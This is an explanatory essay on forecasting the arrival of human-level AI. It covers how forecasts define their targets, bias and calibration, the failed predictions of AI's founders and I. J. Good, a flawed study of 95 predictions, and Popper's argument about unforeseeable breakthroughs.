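# Forecasting the arrival of human-level AI, and planning safety work without a date

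## What a forecast of human-level AI claims, and how it can be wrong

Human-level AI is AI that can do all or nearly all intellectual work as well as people can. Many researchers and companies call it artificial general intelligence (AGI), though they define it differently. The founders of the field, who began work in the 1950s, expected to build it within a generation but did not. Forecasters today still disagree by decades about when it will arrive. Writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues said in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. The median expert in a survey from April and May 2026 put AGI at 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

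The two dates above are for different events. We need to understand what a forecast claims before we can judge how much confidence its date deserves, or what people who work on AI safety must know about the date to plan their work.

### The targets

AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, uses two targets. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor is the point at which machines could do every occupation. The targets sound similar, but the median date in the 2023 survey was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, gives two explanations for this 69-year gap. Language models drafted most of the report's text, which Sarma, Bhatt and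 colleagues then checked. One explanation is that full automation includes economic deployment, and the other is that the question's framing affected the answers. The second seems better, because full automation is defined by what machines could do.

HLMI also has an older and looser meaning: AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Luke Muehlhauser, in a 2016 study for the funder Open Philanthropy, tried to make that testable. His definition requires a machine to match the median paid worker in 95% of the occupations on the US government's list, after at most six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. Other thresholds may suit other purposes. Someone interested in jobs might ask for 70% of occupations at human cost, while someone worried about losing control of AI might pick a few occupations, such as AI research and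 computer security, and ask for the 90th percentile at any cost. Muehlhauser also pointed out that a machine which has just reached human level in the last occupation on the list will probably be far above it in most of the others, so no definition of this kind identifies a moment when machines and humans are equal across most occupations.

The 2027 and 2050 forecasts differ in this way. The AI Futures Project forecasts the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher, which is roughly when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. The project assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no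 more than five times the cost of human labor. The system counts as having arrived when more than half of the institute's panel agree that it exists.

Different definitions explain only part of the gap. Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work, a target close to the institute's, would arrive before 2028. The experts' median of 2050 also makes their forecast look earlier than it is, because it assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. Multiplying that 80% by the 50% chance that a median implies gives about a 40% chance by 2050, and the same method gives about 20% by 2039. These figures are rough, since the medians may come from different people. The institute's panel also answered half a year earlier, before the evaluation report that most changed Lifland and colleagues' forecasts.

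Many forecasts also use a measurement of present systems called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. In May 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated the 80% horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Mythos at 3 hours and 6 minutes, a figure the Forecasting Research Institute cites. The model therefore succeeded on about four in five software tasks of that length, but this does not mean that it could do any three-hour job unattended. Nobody has settled how long a horizon human-level AI would need. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they did not know which horizon corresponds to the full automation of coding, or whether any finite one does.

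### Capability, deployment and effect

Forecasters who agree on a definition of human-level AI may still be predicting different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists (probably inside the company that built the system), when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it measurably changes productivity, employment or security. An AI researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labor until 2045 could both be right.

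The intervals between the three events can be long. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software spreads faster because a company can deliver it to everyone at once over the internet. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. Developers can also hold a capability back. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it limited the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities to a small group of trusted testers (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*).

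The superhuman AI researcher belongs to the first event. The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI falls between the first and the second, because the system must be on sale and a panel must have had time to recognise it. Which event matters depends on the decision. A government that plans retraining for displaced workers can watch the labor market. People who guard against dangerous capabilities have to start from the first event, since a model can do harm or be stolen before it goes on sale.

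### A timeline is a probability for each date

In October 2026 Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, expected AGI in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. A few weeks later his co-founder Shane Legg gave a probability instead, raising his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, as Inc. Russia reported. Giving a probability is more useful because it makes clear that Legg saw a 35% chance of AGI arriving later or never.

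A full timeline gives the probability of arrival by every date. If T is the year of arrival, F(t) is the probability that T is no later than year t. F rises as t moves into the future, but it need not reach 100%, since the event may never happen. The median is the year at which F passes 50%. An 80% interval runs from the year at which F passes 10% to the year at which it passes 90%. The mode is the single most likely year, and it can be far from the median.

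Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the AI Futures forecasters, published such a distribution for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The philosopher Toby Ord discusses it in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay from earlier in 2026, before Kokotajlo and his colleagues moved their dates forward. The most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to some year after 2050. Ord objects that people hear a median of "four years" as roughly three to five, although Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance to arrival within one year and another 10% to arrival more than 25 years away. Ord also divided the distribution by American presidential terms, with 28% for the current one, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later. A planner who prepared only for the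 next term, the most likely one, would be unprepared in nearly two cases out of three.

### Bias and spread

Forecasts can be wrong in two ways, which call for different remedies. Suppose that in 2000 two groups of four people predict the date of an event that eventually happens in 2040.

| | Predictions | Average | Bias | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 2018, 2019, 2021, 2022 | 2020 | 20 years too early | 20 years |
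| Group B | 2010, 2025, 2055, 2070 | 2040 | none | 22.5 years |

Group A has a large bias, an error that leans one way, and hardly any spread, while Group B has no bias and a lot of spread. The average squared error equals the bias squared plus the variance, which measures spread. That is 400 + 2.5 = 402.5 for Group A and 0 + 562.5 = 562.5 for Group B. On average, trusting a random member of Group B is therefore slightly worse than trusting a random member of Group A, even though Group B's average is exactly right.

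Agreement among forecasters is therefore weak evidence that they are correct. Group A's forecasts agree closely but are two decades too early. Anyone who knows of a steady bias can correct for it, in this case by adding 20 years to Group A's next prediction, but this works only while the bias stays the same. The founders of AI predicted dates that were too early. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against the previous 18 months and found that most people, including AI experts, had expected slower progress than occurred. A reader who had learned from the founders to push every date back would have underestimated that progress even more.

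Spread also describes the width of one person's interval. Suppose a forecaster in 2026 gives human-level AI a 10% chance by 2029, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2100, and it arrives in 2033. The forecaster can fairly claim to have been right, because the 80% interval, from 2029 to 2100, contained the event. But a ministry that had read only the median, and scheduled a ten-year safety programme to finish in 2045, would have started it two years after human-level AI arrived. The median was useless for planning because so little of the probability lay near it. Real forecasts are often this wide. Ord's 80% interval for AI with transformative effects runs from 3 years to 100.

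### Calibration, and an event that happens once

A wide interval is easy to defend, so readers need a way to tell honest uncertainty from evasion. When someone makes repeated forecasts, readers can check calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match the results. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days is well calibrated if it rains on about seventy of them. If it rains on only forty, readers have less reason to trust the forecaster's next 70% forecast.

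Human-level AI will arrive once, if at all, and neither outcome would prove a 30% forecast of arrival by 2030 wrong. The outcome would still help to choose between forecasters. If one gave arrival by 2030 a 60% chance and another gave it 6%, arrival by then would favor the first by ten to one, while no arrival would favor the second by a little over two to one (94% against 40%). But this evidence would come too late for anyone who had to decide beforehand, and it could not show whether events that either forecaster gives a 60% or 6% chance happen about that often.

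Forecasters can instead test themselves on questions that resolve sooner. In August 2026, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. Lifland and colleagues calculated that METR's estimates implied a speedup of about that size by November, and they took this as a sign that their model was wrong. One such surprise is weak evidence about calibration, since events given a 4% chance should happen one time in 25, and METR's estimate was itself uncertain. Sarma and colleagues note that the forecasting site Metaculus has a good record on questions that have come due, but they warn that this does not guarantee accuracy about an unprecedented event.

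Another check is the outside view, which means forecasting from how similar cases turned out rather than from the details of the case at hand. Muehlhauser used it in 2016 when he asked how earlier predictions of AI had fared and whether to adjust new ones accordingly. The cases are hard to choose. Predictions from the 1950s and 1960s are a reason to move dates later, those of the last two years are a reason to move them earlier, and the history of electricity is mainly relevant to deployment and effect. Because there are so few cases and none is close, it is safer to use the outside view to widen a forecast's interval than to change its year.

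### A target with no sharp edge

Forecasts of human-level AI assume that people will recognise it when it arrives. Forethought's essay compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain. Hikers at the foot can see the cloud clearly and plan to rope themselves together inside it. As they climb, the haze slowly thickens and then thins, and they can't say at which step they entered the cloud. They were certainly inside it at some point, and the plan to rope up made sense, but thinking of it as a cloud was little help in finding its edge.

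Some people date the arrival of human-level AI to 2026. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters at the launch of the Astra model on 3 September that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, and left users to decide whether Astra qualified. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Measured against that definition, the company's published results were mixed. Astra scored 41.4% on a test of automating multi-step workflows, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

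The most disputed number came from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that puts an AI agent into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports 62.7% on the standard setup, where the model keeps only the notes it writes, and 99.9% on a setup that also preserves its internal reasoning between requests. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and declined to call Astra AGI. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, found the result impressive but expected many failures on open-ended real-world tasks. According to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*, the research firm Forrester classed Astra as an early form of AGI because of how it learns, collaborates and builds tools, while the AGI Society judged that the published evidence did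 not yet support the claim. More testing would settle some of this disagreement, but not whether AGI means economic output, efficiency at learning or something else.

A forecast that doesn't define human-level AI is open to every dispute about what the term means. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its predictions for the next twelve months with "AGI 2027" but does not define AGI, so Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone will grade the prediction. By Brockman's standard, it was already out of date when it appeared. The Forecasting Research Institute's vote among panelists does produce an answer, though strictly it measures expert opinion about AI. Ord instead uses the point at which AI changes the world dramatically, for instance by doubling the global rate of technological progress or making half of all people permanently unemployable.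 This suits planning because most plans need to produce results before such a change, but that point is also hard to define precisely.

Disagreement over when the first human-level system appeared matters most for near-term forecasts. A two-year dispute, such as whether it appeared in 2061 or 2063, would hardly matter for a forecast whose interval spans a century, but two years is longer than the entire time between a forecast made in late 2026 and its predicted date of 2027.

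## Predictions from the 1950s on, and why the difficulty was underestimated

The founders of AI missed by decades, so the exact definition of human-level AI hardly affects how we judge their predictions. It is less clear exactly what they predicted. Most accounts rely on a handful of famous quotations, many of which Muehlhauser (2016) traced to their original texts. He found that the optimism was real and peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that later writers often exaggerate it.

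### What the founders predicted

The field took its name from a plan for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) proposed that ten people work on the subject for two months. They conjectured that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. Their list of problems included using language, forming abstractions and getting machines to improve themselves, and they expected "a significant advance" on at least one of these in a single summer. They set no date for human-level AI, but they badly underestimated how hard the first steps would be. They also thought the main obstacle was people's inability to write good programs, not the size or speed of computers, even though the IBM 701, which their co-author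 Nathaniel Rochester had helped to design, had only about nine kilobytes of memory.

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) describes the organisers' confidence as understandable. They were used to turning complicated problems into simple models that worked, and computers were already doing calculations that had once required highly skilled people. Nobody yet had good reason to think that parsing an English sentence would be harder.

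Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had helped write a program that proved mathematical theorems, gave dates for their predictions. *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), which Simon delivered as an address in November 1957, made four predictions for the next ten years. Computers would win the world chess championship, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics valued, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or statements about them. Simon added that machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future", but he gave no year.

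Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints his reasons at length. Besides the theorem prover, he mentioned a program that learned to tell an A from an O, a computer that designed small electric motors, another that played checkers fairly well, and one at the University of Illinois that composed music. He warned that there were still very few successful programs of this kind. The chess prediction came true after 40 years instead of ten, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

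*Citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998) records an e-mail exchange about where the chess forecast had first appeared. In it, Simon called all four of his predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again. He could defend them partly because only the chess prediction had a sharp test. Other forecasters have also judged their own predictions generously. The inventor Ray Kurzweil published a book in 1999 with many predictions for 2009, and reviews he commissioned gave him scores such as 102 out of 108. When Armstrong and colleagues asked nine volunteers to judge 172 statements from the same book, 27% of the verdicts were "true" and another 15% "weakly true".

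In his most quoted prediction, Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser doubts that this was a forecast of human-level AI, because the surrounding passage is about the division of labor. Simon expected people to keep the jobs where their advantage over machines was greatest, such as operating earth-moving equipment, solving some kinds of unfamiliar problems and serving customers face to face. But people can keep jobs that machines are able to do if the machines are more useful elsewhere. The context therefore shows that Simon did not expect HLMI in AI Impacts' sense, since people would still have been the cheaper choice for some tasks. It does less to qualify his claim about what machines would be able to do, and if the prediction is read as a claim about capability, its deadline passed in 1980.

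Marvin Minsky, another of the Dartmouth organisers, said cautiously in 1961 that machines "may" surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He was 33 then and died in 2016. By 1967 he was convinced that "within a generation" few areas of intellect would remain beyond machines and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 or 30 years, this deadline fell in the 1990s.

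A much bolder prediction attributed to Minsky is probably not his. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach wrote in *Life* magazine that Minsky had told him to expect a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent time with Darrach, complained that Darrach had invented many quotations and described demonstrations that never took place. The article also misspells the name of Shakey, the robot it is about, and calls Alan Turing "Ronald". Darrach reported that other researchers found Minsky's schedule too optimistic and asked for 15 years instead, but there is no more reason to trust him on that.

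Minsky later said that his real view at the time had been closer to John McCarthy's, who in 1977 expected human-level AI to take "five to 500 years" and to depend on new ideas. Muehlhauser could not find McCarthy saying anything like this before 1977. Moravec, a roboticist, wrote that McCarthy had founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade, so the wide range may have been a lesson from the first twenty years. Nothing that happens before 2477 could prove the range wrong, and because McCarthy gave no probabilities, it would not have helped anyone in 1977 choose between preparing for 1985 and 2185.

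### I. J. Good's receding date

The British mathematician I. J. Good publicly revised his forecast several times. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2". That is a range of about 13 to 30 years, or 1972 to 1989, with 1979 as the central date.

By 2026 the wait had reached 67 years, or 3.35 times Good's central guess. He stated his uncertainty as a factor of 1.5, so a fair measure of the miss is how many times his guess must be multiplied by 1.5 to reach 67 years. The answer is almost exactly three, since 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 3.375. If he meant the factor as one standard deviation, he was giving a wait at least this long a chance of about one in 700.

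However, Good's guess applied only if someone built the machine within 100 years, which he considered "odds on", or more likely than not. If he meant a 60% chance, he left a 40% chance of no such machine before 2059, and the one in 700 applies only within the other 60%. An artificial brain in the 2030s would therefore fit his forecast far worse than none before 2059. Good was overconfident about when the machine would arrive if it came within the century, but he was much less sure that it would come by then.

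Good (1962) gave a more detailed argument. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine equal to a human baby would cost many times more, but one equal to the baby Newton would cost only slightly more again, and people could then teach it to design its successors. He guessed 1978 for the whole sequence, at a cost of between about $50 million and $5 billion. He also expected work on artificial intelligence to expand exponentially over roughly the next eight years.

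In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966) thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century. He meant a machine that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. By 1970 his estimate was about 1994, give or take ten years.

| Year of forecast | Central date | Wait | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
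| 1959 | 1979 | 20 years | 1972–1989 |
| 1962 | 1978 | 16 years | none given |
| 1970 | 1994 | 24 years | 1984–2004 |

Between 1962 and 1970, Good moved his predicted date 16 years later, so the wait he expected grew by eight years. The change was not due to a harder target, because his 1962 forecast already included machines that would take over the most difficult problems of science. He was learning that progress was slower than he had assumed, but he did not adjust his forecasts enough, and the last of his ranges ended in 2004 without such machines arriving.

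### People who expected a longer wait

Not everyone who worked on computers agreed with Simon, Minsky and Good. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had signed the Dartmouth proposal, yet in 1963 he wrote that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they came at all. In 1961 he had argued that recognising patterns and translating languages might require a different type of computer, in which large groups of components share each function. He said such a computer would be very difficult for people to invent.

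Shannon made that argument at a panel where John Pierce of Bell Labs, who said he was no expert on computers, also questioned how much they could do. McCarthy told Pierce that his general picture was "almost completely false". Minsky said that an IBM 704 computer with more memory could possibly match human intelligence in fairly broad areas, though he doubted it. (A Samsung phone from 2015 is about 2.9 million times as fast as the 704.) Pierce was not persuaded and asked how long he would have to wait. Other forecasters expected steady but limited progress. In 1960, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance until 1980.

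Muehlhauser points out that most early papers on AI contain no prediction about how fast the field would advance. Researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it, so the surviving predictions probably make the field look more optimistic than it was.

The earliest known survey supports him. In 1972, researchers asked 67 British and American computer scientists, working in or near machine intelligence, when computing systems would show adult human-level intelligence.

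| Expected wait in 1972 | Dates | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years or less | by 1992 | 27% |
| 20 to 50 years | 1992–2022 | 32% |
| more than 50 years | after 2022 | 42% |

The most popular answer is the only one that could still be right, but 59% of respondents chose a period that ended too early. If the 32% in the middle group had spread their answers evenly over its thirty years, the median date would have been around 2014. That is a large error, but the implied wait of 42 years is about twice as long as those in the famous quotations. The survey cannot show what the same people would have said in 1960, when fewer attempts had failed, and nobody asked them how confident they were.

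After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as something to expect within decades. Interest in AI revived in the early 1980s, but Muehlhauser concludes that most of the excitement then was about expert systems, programs that reproduced specialists' decisions in a narrow field. One of them configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving the company about $40 million a year by 1986. At a panel in 1984, senior researchers introduced the term "AI winter" for the collapse they feared would follow if expectations rose too high. A search for forecasts of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992 found only three, all of which extrapolated computing power until it matched an estimate for the human brain. The 1980s boom therefore did not produce a wave of failed dates for human-level AI, and the evidence that booms do so comes mainly from the first one.

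### Why the problem looked easier than it was

Some of AI's founders treated chess as a test of general intelligence because they believed that a few principles lay behind all intelligent behavior and that chess was as good a place as any to find them. The AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum and the historian Pamela McCorduck later remarked that many brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional, and that many brilliant people play chess badly. Deep Blue beat the best human player in 1997 but could do nothing except play chess, so anyone who had used the chess title as a signal of human-level AI would have announced its arrival that year. Later systems have given no reason to doubt that skill at chess can exist without general intelligence.

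Other methods failed only when researchers tried them on larger problems. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for Britain's Science Research Council and blamed many of its disappointments on the combinatorial explosion, the exponential growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets bigger. Suppose a program must choose among ten options at every step. A problem with five steps has 100,000 possible sequences, and a computer that checks a million per second finishes in a tenth of a second. With twenty steps there are 10²⁰ sequences, and the same computer needs about three million years.

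McCarthy and colleagues knew in 1955 that trying every possible answer was inefficient. Researchers wrote rules of thumb to shorten the search, and these worked in simplified settings. But the robot Shakey could barely get down a straight corridor, although *Life* imagined it exploring the moon alone for months. An American advisory committee found in 1966 that no machine had translated general scientific text, and the US government then cancelled its funding for machine translation. After Lighthill's report, the British government ended support for AI research at all but two universities.

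The arithmetic of the combinatorial explosion still holds, but programs can now learn which options are worth examining. DeepMind's AlphaGo used this ability in 2016 to beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, even though Go has far too many positions to search in full. Lighthill's argument explains why the methods of the 1960s stalled, but it is a much weaker reason to expect learning-based methods to stall too.

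The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised forecasts that extrapolated from a working demonstration. He called this the first-step fallacy, because it assumes that success with a simple system is the first step towards an intelligent machine, when the remaining steps may require something else entirely. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. In his 1957 address, for example, Simon extrapolated from a program that could tell an A from an O to machines that would match the whole range of the human mind.

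Dreyfus first set out his criticism in a 1965 report for RAND. He argued that people use context and unconscious recognition to deal with ambiguous language, and that the programs of his time had nothing comparable. Muehlhauser judged these criticisms largely correct and for roughly the right reasons. Armstrong and colleagues were also impressed, but they thought he went too far in concluding that nobody could work directly towards intelligent machines with digital computers.

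That conclusion has proved wrong. Digital computers now handle ambiguous language well, as the mostly machine-written RAND report shows. In that report, Sarma and colleagues describe a case in which an early success did lead to further progress. The language model GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 on MMLU, a test of expert knowledge in 57 subjects, and its successor GPT-4 scored 86.4% by 2023, close to the level of human experts. But Dreyfus was attacking programs made of hand-written rules, and language models learn from data. Their success weakens his claims about computers but does not vindicate the methods he criticised.

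Moravec offered another explanation in 1988. He had noticed that it was fairly easy to make computers do well at checkers or on intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move around. He attributed this pattern, now called Moravec's paradox, to evolution. Animals have had hundreds of millions of years to refine perception and movement, so these skills feel effortless and people do not notice how much computation they need. Abstract reasoning is recent and feels hard. Anyone who ranks problems by how hard people find them will therefore get the order wrong for machines.

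Two of the optimists had partly seen this. Simon expected in 1960 that people would keep their advantage in handling rough surroundings, and Good thought in 1962 that matching a lizard was the main problem. Good still guessed 1978, because knowing which part would be hard did not tell him how hard it would be. Moravec's paradox has weakened a lot for recognising speech and images, but less for physical work. Forecasters who ask about every occupation therefore have to estimate when machines will be able to do physical jobs, while those who leave such jobs out of their definition, as the Forecasting Research Institute mostly does, do not.

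The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell brought several of these criticisms together in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), in which she describes four fallacies:

- **Narrow success as progress towards general intelligence.** This is close to Dreyfus's first-step fallacy, and Deep Blue is an example.
- **Easy for people, easy for machines.** Here Mitchell draws on Moravec's paradox.
- **Wishful mnemonics.** Researchers describe programs with words such as "learn" or "understand" and then forget how little the programs do. Newell and Simon named one of their programs the General Problem Solver, though it solved only certain well-defined puzzles.
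- **Intelligence is all in the brain.** People assume that a machine could have human intelligence without a body, emotions or a culture, and that matching the brain's computing power might be enough.

Recent systems have weakened the objection about narrow success, because a single language model can now write programs, translate and answer questions about law. But Sarma and colleagues warn that a system that beats people in 80% of domains could be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what the remaining 20% contains. The objection about the body has also weakened, at least for office work, because models that learned mostly from text now do much of it. Mitchell could reply that people with bodies and cultures wrote that text.

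The point about wishful mnemonics still applies. Sarma and colleagues note that a model that scores 95% on a "reasoning" test may have learned to recognise the test's format. They also cite research in which GPT-4 correctly guessed missing answer options from MMLU 57% of the time, which suggests that some of the questions may have been in its training data. This makes its high MMLU score a less certain measure of progress.

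### A study of 95 predictions, and an error in it

Quotations from a few famous people cannot show how AI forecasters behave in general. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used 257 predictions from 1950 onwards, which the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had collected from the literature. Of these, 95 gave some kind of date for human-level AI.

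To compare the predictions, Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, the year to which a forecaster gave a 50% chance, or the median when a source reported several experts. If a forecaster mentioned only partial AI or only superintelligent AI, Armstrong used that date unadjusted. This method discards a lot of information. For example, the midpoint rule would turn McCarthy's "five to 500 years" into 2229, a year he never suggested.

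Predictions made at about the same time often differed by fifty years. Armstrong and Sotala tested two popular beliefs about how people choose their dates. The first is that human-level AI is always predicted to be about twenty years away. Such a forecast makes the forecaster's work seem important, but nobody can prove it wrong until the forecaster's career is nearly over. Of the 95 predictions, 34 (36%) put its arrival 16 to 25 years ahead, which Armstrong and Sotala called weak evidence for the belief.

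The other belief is that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. For 55 predictions, the authors could estimate the year the forecaster would die, and they compared it with the year AI was predicted to arrive. If the belief were true, the two years would usually be close together, but they were within five years of each other in only 12 cases (22%), so the authors rejected it.

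They also looked at the 15 predictions whose dates had already passed. The waits in these failed predictions followed much the same pattern as those in the whole collection, which they took as a sign that newer forecasters were repeating old mistakes. *AI timeline predictions*, a post about the same data, similarly reports that recent forecasters expected about as long a wait as the earlier ones who had been wrong.

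Failed predictions are a biased sample because only those whose dates have passed can be included. By 2012, a prediction made in 1970 for 1990 could count as a failure, but one made in 1970 for 2040 could not. Failed predictions should therefore have shorter time horizons on average than the full collection, even if forecasters never changed their habits. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* argues that if the two sets look alike, older and newer predictions probably came from different distributions. However, 15 predictions are too few to settle the question.

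The study's best-known claim, that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, rests on a mistake. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts noticed that the published dataset had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. It had a column for the method behind each prediction, and one possible entry was "expert authority". This seems to have meant that an expert had relied on intuition, or that a non-expert had relied on experts. The label appeared on 62 predictions, matching the number of "experts" in the study, and the other 33 matched the number of "non-experts". Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had misread the column.

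Both groups therefore mixed experts and non-experts, so it is not surprising that they gave similar dates. Good, Moravec, Kurzweil and two other people appeared in both. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter counted as a non-expert, while Darrach, the author of the *Life* article, counted as an expert. Grace thought that only about ten of the 95 entries were obviously in the wrong group, but that this was enough to make the result nearly worthless as evidence about experts.

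For the correction, Armstrong regrouped an edited version of the data by the forecasters' occupations.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

People who worked specifically on AGI were twice as likely as other AI researchers to expect it in 10 to 25 years. Some of them probably chose the subject because they already thought success was near, so the difference does not prove that they knew more. Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse, but he saw a preference for 10 to 25 years in every group except "others".

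Ten years after the correction, Sarma and colleagues repeated the original claim in their RAND report without mentioning the error. Their broader advice not to rely on specific dates does not depend on that claim. Forecasters still disagreed by decades, and they had no feedback to learn from, because human-level AI had never arrived. But the mistaken comparison cannot support the conclusion that AI researchers know no more about the subject than anyone else.

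### How much the old predictions can show

The evidence from this period is thin. Muehlhauser examined an edited collection of 65 individual forecasts and found that about 70% came from three groups: only five from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from futurists who had been in contact with one another since the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. The people who searched for the forecasts worked for MIRI, which one of those futurists had co-founded. People with other contacts might have found quite different forecasts.

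The five early forecasts don't show how far to correct a new one. The wait for Good's prediction is already more than three times as long as he forecast, but that doesn't justify multiplying today's estimates by three. The early forecasts came from a few optimists whose words became famous partly because they were so wrong, and recent forecasts have often predicted slower progress than actually occurred.

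Hindsight also makes the mistakes look more obvious than they were. Muehlhauser tried to imagine how he would have judged the early claims at the time. He thought he might well have believed them after less than 15 hours of study, mostly spent talking with people like Simon and Minsky. After more than 40 hours, he thought he would probably have come closer to Shannon's view, especially if he had read Dreyfus. He said he could not be sure, since he knew what had happened over the next fifty years.

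The old forecasters almost never gave probabilities, so although their dates were clearly too early on the whole, nobody can check their calibration. Simon made a serious error if he meant that a computer chess champion by 1967 was nearly certain, but if he meant only that it was more likely than not, it was the kind of forecast that a careful person gets wrong fairly often.

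## Unforeseen breakthroughs and what they do to a forecast

The forecasters of the 1950s and 1960s had to guess when people would discover methods that nobody knew yet. At about the same time, the philosopher Karl Popper argued that such discoveries cannot be predicted. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) he attacked Marxism and other theories meant to foretell the course of history. According to a summary in Mises Wire, he reasoned that the growth of knowledge influences human history, and that nobody can predict the course of history because nobody can predict by rational methods how knowledge will grow.

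The argument depends mainly on its second step. Popper defended that step by reasoning that anyone who could predict a discovery in full would already have made it. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre later illustrated this with a Stone Age conversation in which one person predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years, and another asks what a wheel is. By explaining the hub, the spokes and the rim, the first person has already invented it.

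Part of this argument doesn't apply to forecasts of human-level AI, because a forecaster can say what a machine will do without knowing how it will work. But the date it arrives depends on how it will work. If human-level AI needs a breakthrough, meaning a new idea or method that nobody can specify in advance, then Popper's argument rules out describing that breakthrough today, though not obviously estimating when it will come. Insurers know roughly how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones, and researchers might make discoveries at a similarly regular rate.

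In a 2013 post for MIRI, Muehlhauser described a case in which extrapolating a trend worked. At the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship, David Levy asked participants when a program would beat the human world champion. Of the 43 who answered, one correctly said 1997, 13 chose years from 1992 to 1995, 28 chose years from 1998 to 2056, and one said never. Chess programs had improved steadily for two decades by then, and people who extended the trend got almost exactly the right year without needing to know which programming tricks would produce the improvement.

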